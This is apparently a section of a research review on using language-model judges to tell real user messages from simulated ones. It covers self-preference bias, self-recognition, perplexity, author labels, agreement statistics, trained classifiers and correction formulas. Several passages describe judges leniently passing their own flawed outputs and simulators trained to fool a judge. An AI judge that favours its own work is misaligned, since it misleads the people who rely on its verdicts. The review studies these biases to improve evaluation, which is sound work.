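The finding may not hold here, since the models wrote passages instead of conversational replies and weren't trying to pass as people. A persona prompt could remove the habits that a judge recognises. The judges were also fairly weak, with average scores between 52 and 65, and none is a current model.

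### Evidence from quality ratings

Dou and colleagues checked for self-bias before choosing GPT-4o to rate assistants in SimulatorArena. They had five models rate human conversations with different assistants and found no sign that any model favoured its own assistant. In the tutoring task, GPT-4o rated its own assistant highest, but three of the other four models also rated GPT-4o's assistant highest. So did the users, who gave it an average of 8.41 out of 10.

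This finding doesn't carry over to SimulatorArena's Turing test, where GPT-4o judged simulated users played by GPT-4o. Rating how much an assistant helps a student is a different task from deciding whether the student is real. A model can rate assistants fairly and still miss the habits of its own writing when it judges whether a student is real.

Larger studies of quality ratings disagree about whether judges favour their own replies. Spiliopoulou and colleagues collected ratings of 5,364 responses from nine models, with three people rating each response. Compared with what people's ratings warranted, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own responses too high, while Llama 3 8B scored its own too low. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own family. The effects were small, but as large as the difference in quality between some of the models. The main pattern remained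 when the researchers replaced people's ratings with the average rating from judges outside the model's family, which suggests that testers who have no human ratings can use unrelated judges as the reference.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that all eight of its judges favoured their own answers when ranking medical answers. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Even the two Qwen models favoured their own answers, which ranked last overall. Part of the 1.22 arises because the other judges also move their own answers up, which pushes everyone else's down. This effect is small with eight judges. If each moved its own answer up by about 1.07 positions and pushed the other seven down equally, the measured difference would be 1.22. With only two judges, half of the difference would come from the other judge.

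Two other studies found no such effect after similar corrections. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracted both the human rating and the average effect for unrelated judges. The remaining family preferences were at most 0.035 standard deviations, well within the range expected by chance. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), apparent self-preference disappeared when judges didn't know who had produced the material and the researchers controlled for its quality and each judge's severity. Labels naming the source did change the scores, so a tester should remove model names from anything the judge reads.

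Comparing a judge only with people can also make it seem biased towards itself when it isn't. If a judge prefers long responses more than people do and also writes long ones, it will seem to favour its own. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), ten of the twelve judges had a stronger average preference for the longer response than people did. To correct for preferences that judges share, *PRIMEAPE* measures how much more each judge prefers a related model's responses than people do, then subtracts the same figure for six control judges.

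### When the judge and generator share a developer

Tests of human and generated conversation often use a judge and a generator from the same developer.

| Study or benchmark | Judge | Related generator |
|---|---|---|
| SimulatorArena | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| MirrorBench, main results | Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet, one of six simulators |
| 2024 Turing test study | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
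| Inverse Turing Bench | GPT-5.5 and other OpenAI models | GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 |
| Role-vector study | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 |

Some conclusions hold up even when the same model is both generator and judge. In SimulatorArena, giving the document-writing simulator a target length greatly reduced its Turing distance. GPT-4o filled both roles before and after this change, so a constant bias can't explain the improvement. A style-dependent bias still could, if the new instructions removed something that GPT-4o detects but other judges don't.

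In the role-vector study, GPT-5 Mini rated real messages as much more user-like than GPT-5's reconstructions. If GPT-5 Mini favoured text from its related model, the true difference would be even larger. If it rated GPT-5's text unusually harshly, which the results of Ji and colleagues suggest is possible, an unrelated judge would find a smaller difference.

Results near 50%, such as the smallest distance in SimulatorArena, are less reliable because GPT-4o may have missed habits it shares with the simulator that another judge would notice. Rankings of generators from several developers are also uncertain if one of those developers made the judge. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) never lets a judge score its own output, but this doesn't remove any preference for related models, which the study measures separately. For a ranking, it is safer to use only judges unrelated to every generator, or to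 leave out each judge's verdicts on its own family and correct for differences in leniency.

For a single simulator, a tester can have a judge from another developer read the same pairs. If GPT-4o is right 55% of the time and an equally sensitive unrelated judge is right 80% of the time, GPT-4o's low score is due more to GPT-4o itself than to how human the simulator's replies are.

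## Why a model may treat its own text differently

A model may rate its own text too highly and still label it as generated, because the likely reasons it treats its own text differently do not affect rating and labeling in the same way.

Self-recognition is a model's ability to recognise text it generated. When a judge rates quality, recognising its own answer may lead it to favour that answer. In a real-versus-generated test, the same ability should help the judge identify the generated reply.

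Familiarity needs no recognition. A text is familiar to a judge if the judge's own model gives it a high probability, and researchers measure this with perplexity:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here p₁ is the probability of the first word or word fragment, p₂ is the probability of the second given the first, and so on. The perplexity is 2 if every word has a probability of one half, and 10 if every word has a probability of one tenth. Familiar text therefore has low perplexity. The judge may treat such text as normal, and so as human, which would give its own model too high a pass rate. But a judge could also treat very predictable wording as a sign of a machine, so the direction of the effect isn't certain.

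| Possible cause | Expected effect on a quality rating | Expected effect on a human-or-generated verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Self-recognition | Own text scores higher | The judge catches its own text more often |
| Familiarity | Own text scores higher | Own text passes as human more often, unless the judge distrusts predictable wording |
| Shared training data | Either effect extends to related models | Either effect extends to related models |
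| Visible author labels | Scores follow the label | The label may give away the answer |

Nearly all the evidence on these causes comes from quality ratings.

### Recognising one's own summaries

The claim that models favour their own text because they recognise it comes mainly from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). The researchers sampled 2,000 news articles from XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, two collections that include summaries written by people. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 2 also summarised the articles. Each model then read one of its own summaries next to one by a person or another model. In separate prompts, the researchers asked the model which summary it had written and which was better. They ran every comparison with the summaries in both orders and averaged the model's confidence.

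GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The other two models did worse, but still better than chance. All three found it easiest to tell their own summaries from human ones. Llama 2 couldn't tell its summaries from those of the other models.

The models also read summaries one at a time and answered whether they had written them. GPT-3.5's average confidence that it was the author was 88% for its own summaries, 89% for GPT-4's and 77% for people's. It seems to have detected a difference between machine and human writing rather than anything specific to its own, but a judge in a real-versus-generated test needs only that difference. GPT-4 rarely identified a summary as its own. Its average confidence was 4% for its own summaries, 1% for people's and 20% for Llama 2's.

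The models also tended to prefer their own summaries, most strongly over summaries written by people. To check whether this preference was justified, the researchers collected 900 comparisons from human annotators. The annotators chose GPT-4's summary over GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and over Llama 2's 63% of the time, a much smaller lead than GPT-4 gave itself. The reported figures only compare models' summaries with each other, so they don't show whether the models were wrong to prefer their own summaries to human ones.

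Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, training each model further on examples from 500 articles to pick its own summary from a pair. Recognition accuracy rose above 90%. The models' preference for their own summaries also rose, roughly linearly with recognition accuracy, and training on one collection carried over to the other.

The researchers ruled out some other explanations. Judges didn't generally prefer the fine-tuned models' summaries to the original models', so models weren't recognising their own summaries because they were better. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing lengths or counting vowels, fell on the same line as the others, so fine-tuning in general didn't explain the change.

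None of this shows that recognition causes the preference, as Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge. The training always rewarded a model for choosing its own summary, so the model may have learned to make that choice whatever the question. Both scores would then rise together even if recognition had no effect on how the model judged a text. Training on length or vowels can't exclude this, because those tasks didn't reward the model for choosing its own summary. Both answers could also depend on a third factor, such as a liking for a certain sentence rhythm.

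### Familiar text

In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed that models favour their own text because it is familiar. On their account, judges favour text with low perplexity, and a model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model. If familiarity is the whole explanation, a judge should favour another model's text just as much when it is equally familiar.

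Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared the two accounts. Their judges checked answers against one requirement at a time, for example that a text contain no commas or that a piece of code pass a certain test. For these tasks a program could determine the right verdict. The researchers counted how often a judge passed a requirement that the answer had in fact failed, and calculated:

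ratio = wrong passes for the judge's own answers / wrong passes for unrelated models' answers

Both terms are rates, so a ratio of 1 means that the judge treats its own answers like anyone else's. For nine judges, the researchers could also measure perplexity, which they used to sort the answers each judge read into four groups, from most to least familiar. In the most familiar group, the ratio was 1.48 for code and 1.03 for medical conversations, where a vote among several models replaced the program. The judges were therefore still more lenient towards their own code than towards other code that was about as familiar.

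This is only moderate evidence against the familiarity account. A ratio of 1.03 is close to no effect, and a judge's own answers could still be the most familiar in the group.

Recognition made a bigger difference. Pombal and colleagues asked the judges whether they had written each answer. For the judges' own code, the ratio was 1.88 when they answered yes and 0.72 when they answered no. This fits the idea that judges favour what they recognise, but a simpler explanation is that judges may claim code that looks good to them, and they would tend to pass that code whether or not they claimed it. This could be tested by checking whether judges are equally lenient towards other models' code that they wrongly claim.

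### Related models and machine text in general

Self-recognition in the strict sense should affect only how a judge treats its own text, but some judges also favour related models. On the code tests, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failed code as that of unrelated models, and 12 times as likely to wrongly pass failed code from GPT-oss-120B, another OpenAI model. Compared with the same baseline, GPT-oss-120B was 6 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failed code and 9 times as likely to wrongly pass GPT-5's.

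These ratios probably overstate the bias, because mistakes in a strong model's code are harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues repeated the calculation for GPT-5 within groups of code that all the judges found about equally hard to assess. The ratio ranged from 7 to 15 in three groups and was zero in the easiest group. GPT-oss-120B's leniency towards GPT-5 could therefore come partly from the quality of GPT-5's code.

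Shared training data is a plausible reason for family effects, since models that learn from the same examples come to write alike. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond the Surface* that training two different models on the same data reduced self-preference in both. If the two models write alike, each has less reason to favour its own text over the other's. In a real-versus-generated test, a judge from another developer could respond to generated text much as a model from the generator's own family would, if the judge and the generator had learned from similar material.

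Some model preferences extend to machine text from any source. In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) asked models to recommend one of two products that differed only in whether a person or GPT-4 had written the description. GPT-4 chose the product with its own description in about 88% of cases. Mixtral-8x22B, from a different developer, chose GPT-4's description in about 95%, so GPT-4's preference can't simply be for its own text. Human research assistants chose GPT-4's description in only 28%.

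The models' preference was less clearly a mistake when they judged abstracts of scientific papers. GPT-4 preferred its own abstracts to the human ones 77% of the time, but the research assistants also preferred GPT-4's, 60% of the time. Laurito and colleagues call their human comparison preliminary, and some of the models strongly favoured whichever option came first. The models are also old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

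A model that generally rates machine text highly will not necessarily judge it to be human. In Turing test transcripts, GPT-4o treated politeness and perfect grammar as signs of a machine, though the same traits might have earned a high score in a quality rating.

### How much self-preference is left after better controls

Some apparent self-preference may just be poor judgment. A model that answers a question wrongly is likely to struggle when it has to judge answers to that question, and may choose its own wrong answer because it can't tell which is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, built a baseline to separate this from bias:

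1. They take a question on which the judge's own answer is worse than a reference answer, and record how likely the judge is to vote for its own.
2. They replace the judge's answer with another model's, which is also worse than the reference, and ask again.
3. They subtract the second probability from the first.

Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers to multiple-choice questions with an average probability of 62.0%. Its probability of voting for other models' wrong answers to the same questions was about 43%, so only the 19.3-point difference can count as self-preference.

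Across 37,448 comparisons, which reproduced four earlier studies, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The effect reversed for the news summaries from Panickssery and colleagues' study. On XSUM, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries an average probability of 47%, compared with about 70% for other models' inferior summaries. However, this comparison used only 104 of GPT-4's summaries, and the labels for which ones were inferior came from GPT-5.

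The baseline also helps with a disagreement about model size. Chen and colleagues measured self-preference by comparing a judge's verdicts with those of three other models. They found that it fell from 41.7 percentage points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 2.1 for one with 14 billion parameters, and recommended larger judges. Roytburg and colleagues tested models from the same series on similar general instructions:

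| Qwen2.5 judge | Probability of voting for its own inferior answer | Excess over other models' inferior answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest model picks its own bad answers about half the time, but it picks bad answers from other sources about as often, so it is probably guessing. The larger models make fewer such mistakes, but a larger share of the remaining ones is specific to their own text. A judge can therefore become more accurate and more biased toward its own text at the same time.

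The baseline has its own weaknesses. Two answers can both be worse than the reference without being equally bad. If some of the replacement answers come from models related to the judge, subtracting the baseline will also hide part of any preference the judge has for its whole model family.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found larger effects with a different method. They paired answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored almost equally, and counted how often each of 20 other models chose its own answer in both orders of presentation. They then subtracted a baseline: how often the model chose a designated answer in equally matched pairs that didn't include its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%.

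Of the 20 models Yang and colleagues tested, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had no significant bias. The results show no clear correlation between the quality of a model's answers and its bias, although the paper's introduction says that stronger models often have a larger bias. Even among the 13 models that could reliably tell a good answer from a bad one, six favoured themselves by more than 8 percentage points, four disfavoured themselves by more than 8 points, and three were in between.

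Their baseline also corrects for less than they suggest. It counts each pair of other models' answers twice, designating a different answer each time, so the result depends only on how consistently the model decides. It doesn't measure which kinds of answers the model prefers, so a general preference for long answers could still look like self-preference.

### What labels do

A label can show how a judge treats text it is told is its own, because it gives information about the author without changing the text. In the summarisation study, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever XSUM summary the prompt labelled as theirs, even when the label was false. The labels made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail or when Llama 2 was the judge.

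*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* describes a test that removed writing style. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, then rated the sets on a scale from 1 to 7. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% for guessing. The judges showed no self-preference in the controlled test without labels. However, labelling a set "your own selection" rather than "another language model" raised its average score by 0.43 points, regardless of which model had chosen it.

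The researchers take this as evidence against familiarity, because a model's own choices should be familiar to it.

 The evidence is weak, though, since every model chose from the same sentences, and perplexity depends mostly on wording.

In a follow-up with full-length research proposals, labeling proposals as the judge's own work raised overall scores by 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered feasibility scores.

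*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, November 2026) varied only the filename that the judge saw, such as "Document_from_Claude" or "Document_from_Sergey". GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon scored four texts that Popov had written without AI. The judges did not consistently favor their own labels. On a scale from 0 to 10, Gemini scored texts with its own label 0.05 points higher on average than texts with a rival's, while GPT scored them 0.04 lower and Claude 0.10 lower. The effect varied widely between texts. Claude's own label lowered its score for a book extract by 0.56 points and raised its score for an exam answer by 0.75.

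Popov then had the three developers' models write 90 texts. All three judges scored these texts slightly higher under a human name than under a model's name, by 0.11 to 0.13 points. With no author label, GPT scored text from its own family 0.34 points higher than expected from the other judges and generators, Gemini scored its own 0.55 higher, and Claude scored its own 0.28 lower. Some current judges therefore still treat their own family's text differently when the author is unlabeled.

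The direction of a judge's bias can change with the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 disfavoured its own answers in the study by Yang and colleagues, but in the code tests it was 1.8 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models.

### Which remedies suit this test

A judge from another developer is the safest remedy because it leaves the texts as they are, but it doesn't remove habits that most models share. Pombal and colleagues had five judges from different developers vote on the code tests. The ratio was 20 for GPT-5 alone and 4 for the group's verdicts. It stayed above 1 partly because the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

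The related judge may still be worth keeping as an extra detector. If it recognises its own model's habits, it could find differences that the others miss. The tester should report its verdicts separately, since a majority vote would hide them.

In this test, labels that show authorship, including filenames, can reveal the answer as well as sway the judge, and hiding them takes almost no effort. Traces of the author in the writing itself should stay, because the judge is supposed to find them.

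Paraphrasing works for quality ratings. When Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in one style, the self-preference of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points. But paraphrasing doesn't suit a test of whether a judge can recognize human replies. If a model rewrote "is it safe to drink the rain" as "Could you tell me whether rainwater is safe to drink?", the judge would no longer be reading a human's words. Rewriting only the generated reply would amount to testing a different generator.

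Paraphrasing can still serve as a separate experiment. If a judge is right 85% of the time on the original pairs and 60% after a third model rewrites both replies, most of its success probably depended on wording. If the rewriting kept the meaning, the 60% figure shows roughly how well the judge can tell people from the generator by what they ask or say. It shouldn't replace the 85% figure as a measure of realism.

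Structured criteria have a smaller and less certain effect. Yang and colleagues had judges compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then took the majority verdict. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% across four strongly biased judges, but the reduction was 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat and much smaller for the other three. In the code tests, judges favoured their own output even when each criterion had a definite answer. Criteria for a real-versus-generated test also have to cover style, where a judge is most likely to recognise its own habits.

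Asking the judge to reason for longer doesn't seem to help with self-preference. When Pombal and colleagues increased Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning on an instruction-following test, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from about 1 to about 1.6. Roytburg and colleagues found that written reasoning reduced self-preference in some judges and increased it in others.

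Activation steering changes the judge's internal activity. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared the activity of Llama 3.1 8B when it wrongly preferred its own summary with its activity when it judged fairly. They added the difference to the model's activity while it judged new summaries. Three of their four versions reversed 97% of the unjustified votes for its own summaries, but they also reversed 47% to 93% of the justified ones. The method seems to have pushed the judge away from its own text more than it improved its judgment. In a real-versus-generated test, a similar push might change how often the judge calls its own model's replies human without making it better at telling them from real ones. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which developers of closed models don't usually give.

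### From rating quality to identifying authors

Testers need a baseline here too, and the crossed comparison of judges and generators provides one. Bias may also vary between models in this task, so testers can't assume that a new judge will have the same bias as the last one.

A model's bias towards its own text in quality scores doesn't predict which way it will lean when judging whether a reply is human or generated. In the summarisation study, all three models preferred their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was human-written, and human summaries were also the easiest for them to tell from their own. A judge like that would give its own replies high marks for quality and correctly label them as generated. There is also no way to convert the size of the bias, 0.3 points on a quality scale, into a change in pass rate.

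The recognition results, like those of Ji and colleagues, may not hold for a generator set up to pass as a person. A persona prompt for short, careless messages would probably also make the text less familiar to the judge.

A tester with an open-weight judge could compare the two main explanations. For each generated reply, they would record its perplexity under the judge model, whether the judge labels it as its own, and whether the judge labels it as human. If familiarity makes text seem human, replies with low perplexity should be labeled human more often, whichever model wrote them. If recognition matters more, the judge should label its own replies as generated more often than another model's replies with the same perplexity.

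## Checking the judge against people and trained classifiers

A tester who knows the author of every text can measure the judge's accuracy by counting its mistakes, without an outside check. But if the judge can't tell a simulator's replies from real ones, people may still be able to, and even if they can't, the replies may still differ. The tester therefore needs human judges before claiming that people can't tell the replies apart, and the most sensitive detector available, such as a classifier trained on labelled examples of both kinds of text, before claiming that there is no difference.

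### A difference that people miss

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, tested people, language models and a simple classifier on the same material. They collected people's and models' explanations of short stories about lies, irony and misunderstandings, kept only the correct ones, and paired each model explanation with a human one. Then 3,824 people each judged one pair, about half with explanations from GPT-4 and half from GPT-5. Each model also judged the pairs that contained its own explanations.

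People who had to pick the human answer over GPT-5's did little better than chance, with a sensitivity (d′) of 0.27, or roughly 55% accuracy. As the judge, GPT-5 had a d′ of 2.01, or roughly 90% accuracy. A classifier that used only 12 features, including length, punctuation and typing errors, was right 92.5% of the time, so the answers differed in ways that a simple program could measure.

The cues participants relied on explain part of this. GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, so length was a good clue. GPT-5's answers were about as long as people's, but participants still treated long answers as machine-written and made little use of punctuation and typing errors. Participants who often used chatbots did better when asked to pick the AI answer.

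Half of the trials asked for the human answer and half for the AI answer. GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer in both cases, so its d′ was 0.79 when it had to find the AI answer and −1.11 when it had to find the human one. GPT-5's results hardly changed with the question. Asking both questions about a sample of pairs is an easy way to detect this bias in a judge.

A judge's explanations are less useful as a check. GPT-5 listed greater detail and readability as signs of AI, but it was more likely to call an answer human when the answer was more detailed and readable. Its high accuracy may also not carry over to other generators, since the generated answers it judged were its own, written without instructions to imitate a person.

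### People against Claude Sonnet 4.6

Wang and colleagues compared human judges with an LLM judge on simulated users. They recruited 360 people online and excluded anyone who got fewer than 75% of the comprehension questions right. Each participant read the histories of ten users and, for each user, chose between the real reply and a simulated one. Six people judged each pair.

The three simulators were versions of the same small model. One had only learned to copy real replies. The other two had further training, one with a reward for similarity to the real reply and the other, Turing-RL, with a reward based on an LLM judge's verdict. The table shows how often people mistook the simulated reply for the real one.

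| Simulator | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Copying only | 49% | 41% |
| Similarity reward | 50% | 52% |
| Turing-RL | 57% | 50% |

On chat, people picked Turing-RL's replies over the real ones 57% of the time, which suggests that its replies fitted their idea of the user better than the user's own did. Its lead over the other two simulators is statistically significant, but people already couldn't tell those simulators' replies from real ones. Turing-RL would rank last on chat by Turing distance, because its score is the furthest from 50%.

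On Reddit, people found no clear difference between Turing-RL and the simulator with the similarity reward, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored Turing-RL higher. Wang and colleagues advise treating the human results as evidence of broad trends, especially on Reddit. Participants averaged 73 seconds per Reddit judgment and 51 seconds per chat judgment, and the Reddit judgments also took longer per word. A win rate near 50% on Reddit may partly reflect how hard the task was for people.

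For 50 users in each domain, Wang and colleagues also compared the human judges' majority vote with Sonnet's verdict. Sonnet was at least as accurate as people in most conditions, and about equal to them on Turing-RL's chat replies. This supports using Sonnet as a judge, but with 50 users the margin of error on each accuracy can reach 14 percentage points. Leaving out Sonnet's undecided cases also gave it an advantage.

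A majority vote's accuracy also differs from a single reader's. If six people are each right 60% of the time, their votes are independent, and a coin settles ties, the majority is right 68% of the time. If each is right 43% of the time, as people were with Turing-RL on chat, the majority is right 37% of the time. Because voting exaggerates readers' tendency to be right or wrong, a tester should report individual accuracy too.

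### Which people set the standard

Human accuracy depends heavily on who is judging. In *TURING* (Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues, 2026), 214 participants judged texts from ten genres. They were right about 59% of the time and leaned slightly towards answering "human". Two automatic detectors reached 88% on the same texts.

In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) instead tested 19 students and researchers who worked on language technology, using texts in their native languages. Their accuracy averaged 87.6% across 16 datasets, but ranged from about 50% on Arabic dialect tweets and Vietnamese Wikipedia articles to 100% on some news articles. The texts and test formats differ too much between the two studies to attribute the whole gap in accuracy to expertise. A claim that people can't tell human text from generated text should specify the people and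 texts it covers.

When a model judges more accurately than people do, their disagreement with it is no reason to doubt it, but their verdicts are still the right standard for a claim about what people notice. In Zhao and colleagues' study, GPT-5 would reject many answers that most people would accept, so a low score from such a judge doesn't show that a simulator would fail to convince people.

### Agreement beyond chance

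Two judges can be equally accurate and still make mistakes on different pairs. In a paired test, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their mistakes are unrelated, the expected agreement is:

expected = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

Cohen's kappa measures how far the actual agreement exceeds this:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

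*Beyond accuracy* (2020), a study of image recognition, uses kappa to test whether people and models fail on the same items. Suppose an LLM judge and a human judge are each right on 70 of 100 pairs. If their errors are independent, their expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, but their actual agreement could be very different.

| | Both right | Both wrong | Only one right | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
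| Same mistakes | 70 | 30 | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| Unrelated mistakes | 49 | 9 | 42 | 58% | 0 |
| No shared mistakes | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40% | −0.43 |

In the last row, no simulated reply fools both the LLM judge and the person. Their equal accuracy is a coincidence, and a new simulator could easily fool only one of them.

In the 2024 Turing test study by Rathi and colleagues, GPT-4 and the human readers agreed on 56% of verdicts. Given their accuracies, they would agree on 50% by chance, so kappa is only about 0.11. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 agreed on 69%, and their kappa is about 0.31. GPT-4's mistakes were more like GPT-3.5's than like people's.

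A low kappa can also come from a difference in accuracy, because a judge with fewer mistakes can't share all the mistakes of a worse one. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) derives a general upper limit for an accuracy gap d:

κ ≤ (1 − d)² / (1 + d²)

If the judge's accuracy differs from people's by 30 percentage points, kappa can't exceed 0.45, and the limit is lower for some pairs of accuracies. For example, if people are right 60% of the time and the judge 90%, kappa can't exceed 0.29, even if the judge only makes mistakes that people also make. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that researchers have used kappa on classifiers with very different accuracies, where a high value was impossible.

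Agreement between people is a useful reference point for the judge's agreement with them. *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.54 among annotators who judged whether Hindi texts came from a person or a model. This version of kappa is for more than two raters and measures agreement on verdicts rather than mistakes, so it isn't directly comparable with the numbers above. A tester should calculate the same measure for pairs of people and for the judge paired with each person.

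This requires several human verdicts on each item. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) shows that kappa then depends on whether the model tends to be right on the items that most people get right. Wang and colleagues have six votes per pair, which would allow this analysis, and they call for a closer study of where the judge and people disagree.

An LLM judge and human readers can agree closely and both be wrong. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) asked shoppers how satisfied they had been during conversations with an AI shopping assistant. An LLM judge and outside readers then estimated the shoppers' satisfaction from the text. The judge's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the readers' estimates, but only 0.17 with the shoppers' own reports. The readers' estimates did no better, with a correlation of 0.16 with the shoppers' reports.

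### What trained classifiers find

Meshi and colleagues also tested how much training improves a judge. They had 4,146 real conversations and 3,549 in which a simulator played the shopper. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with a prompt but no examples, classified 57% of them correctly. Since 54% of the conversations were real, always answering "human" would have done almost as well. After training on labelled conversations, the same model was 99% accurate on new ones.

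The prompted judge had therefore missed a large difference. A classifier that used only single words and pairs of neighbouring words reached 92%, so much of the difference was in word choice. Meshi and Goldman (2026), in a post also titled *ConvApparel*, mention flawless grammar and overly predictable turn-taking as other signs of generated replies.

The trained classifier gave simulated conversations an average probability of 0.4% of being human. This is strong evidence that they differ from real ones, but it hardly helps to rank the three simulators, because they all scored close to zero. The two that drew on real conversations behaved more like people than the third on most measures, such as message length and how often shoppers accepted a recommendation.

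In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues had nine open-weight models imitate users of X, Bluesky and Reddit. For each model and platform, they trained BERT, a small language model, to separate the imitations from human messages. When the models had only a description of the user, BERT's accuracy on new messages never fell below 85%. They then gave the models samples of the user's writing and related earlier posts, and picked the most human-looking of 20 candidate replies. BERT was still right about 70% to 80% of the time.

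A second classifier, which used interpretable features, relied heavily on how toxic the messages were. Emotional language also differed between people and models. Pagan and colleagues argue that human readers overlook such differences, but their experiment included no human readers.

The classifiers may also have succeeded partly because of the study's design. The models were instructed to write a single sentence, and the human messages were a random sample rather than replies to the same posts. Length and subject matter could therefore have helped the classifiers identify some of the imitations.

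Trained classifiers can fail badly on a generator they haven't seen. Meshi and colleagues trained one classifier only on conversations from the simulator that had instructions but no real examples. It recognised all of that simulator's new conversations as generated, but only 4.1% of those from a second simulator, which was trained on real conversations. It gave the second simulator's conversations an average probability of 96.3% of being human, which a tester could easily mistake for a large gain in realism. A classifier trained on the more realistic simulator's conversations did much better, recognising 96.4% of those from the simpler one.

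A tester should therefore retrain the classifier for each new generator and test it on users and conversations that are not in its training data. The table shows how to read the results together, where "high" means clearly above 50% in a paired test.

| LLM judge | People | Trained classifier | What the results support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 50% | Near 50% | Near 50% | None of the three found a difference |
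| Near 50% | Near 50% | High | There is a difference that people and the judge miss |
| Near 50% | High | High | The judge is a poor substitute for people |
| High | Near 50% | High | The judge notices something that people miss |

Even the result in the first row doesn't prove that the texts are the same. The classifier in *ConvApparel* needed many examples to reach 99%, so a classifier near 50% may just need more data. In Pagan and colleagues' study, some of the models that were hardest for BERT to detect also differed from people on the largest number of topics and emotions.

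### Correcting the judge's errors in unlabelled text

In a real-versus-generated test, the tester already knows how many texts are human. A correction is useful when the tester applies the judge to unlabelled text, for example to estimate how many messages in a public collection people actually wrote. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

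human share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The observed share is the proportion of texts that the judge calls human. Sensitivity here means the judge's accuracy on human texts (not d′), and specificity means its accuracy on generated texts. The tester measures both on a calibration set, a separate collection of texts with known authors.

Suppose the judge correctly labels 90% of human texts and 70% of generated ones, and calls 540 of 1,000 unlabelled messages human. The estimated share of human messages is (0.54 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.24 / 0.60 = 40%. With 400 human messages and 600 generated ones, the judge would call 360 of the human messages and 180 of the generated ones human, which makes 540.

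The two accuracies are also estimates. The 95% confidence interval around the 40% is about ±11 points with 100 calibration texts of each kind, and about ±6 with 1,000 of each. Lee and colleagues usually need people to label the calibration set, but here the tester can generate as many machine texts as needed and only has to find human texts with reliable sources.

The correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. With GPT-4o's accuracies on Turing test transcripts, 92% for people and 25% for machines, the denominator would be 0.17. If such a judge called 80% of the texts human, the estimated human share would be 29%, but if it called 85% human, the estimate would be 59%.

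The formula is valid only if the judge's accuracy on human texts and its accuracy on generated texts are each the same for the calibration texts as for the unlabelled texts. Lee and colleagues show that it remains valid when the proportion of human texts differs between the two sets. It is not valid if the sets contain different kinds of human or generated text and this changes how often the judge is right.

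The formula can fail on conversations from a simulator the classifier wasn't trained on. The classifier in *ConvApparel* was 100% accurate on both real conversations and those from the simulator it had trained on, so the formula would leave the observed share unchanged. On an equal mix of real conversations and ones from the unfamiliar simulator, the classifier would label about 97% of them human, and the corrected estimate would also be 97% instead of 50%.

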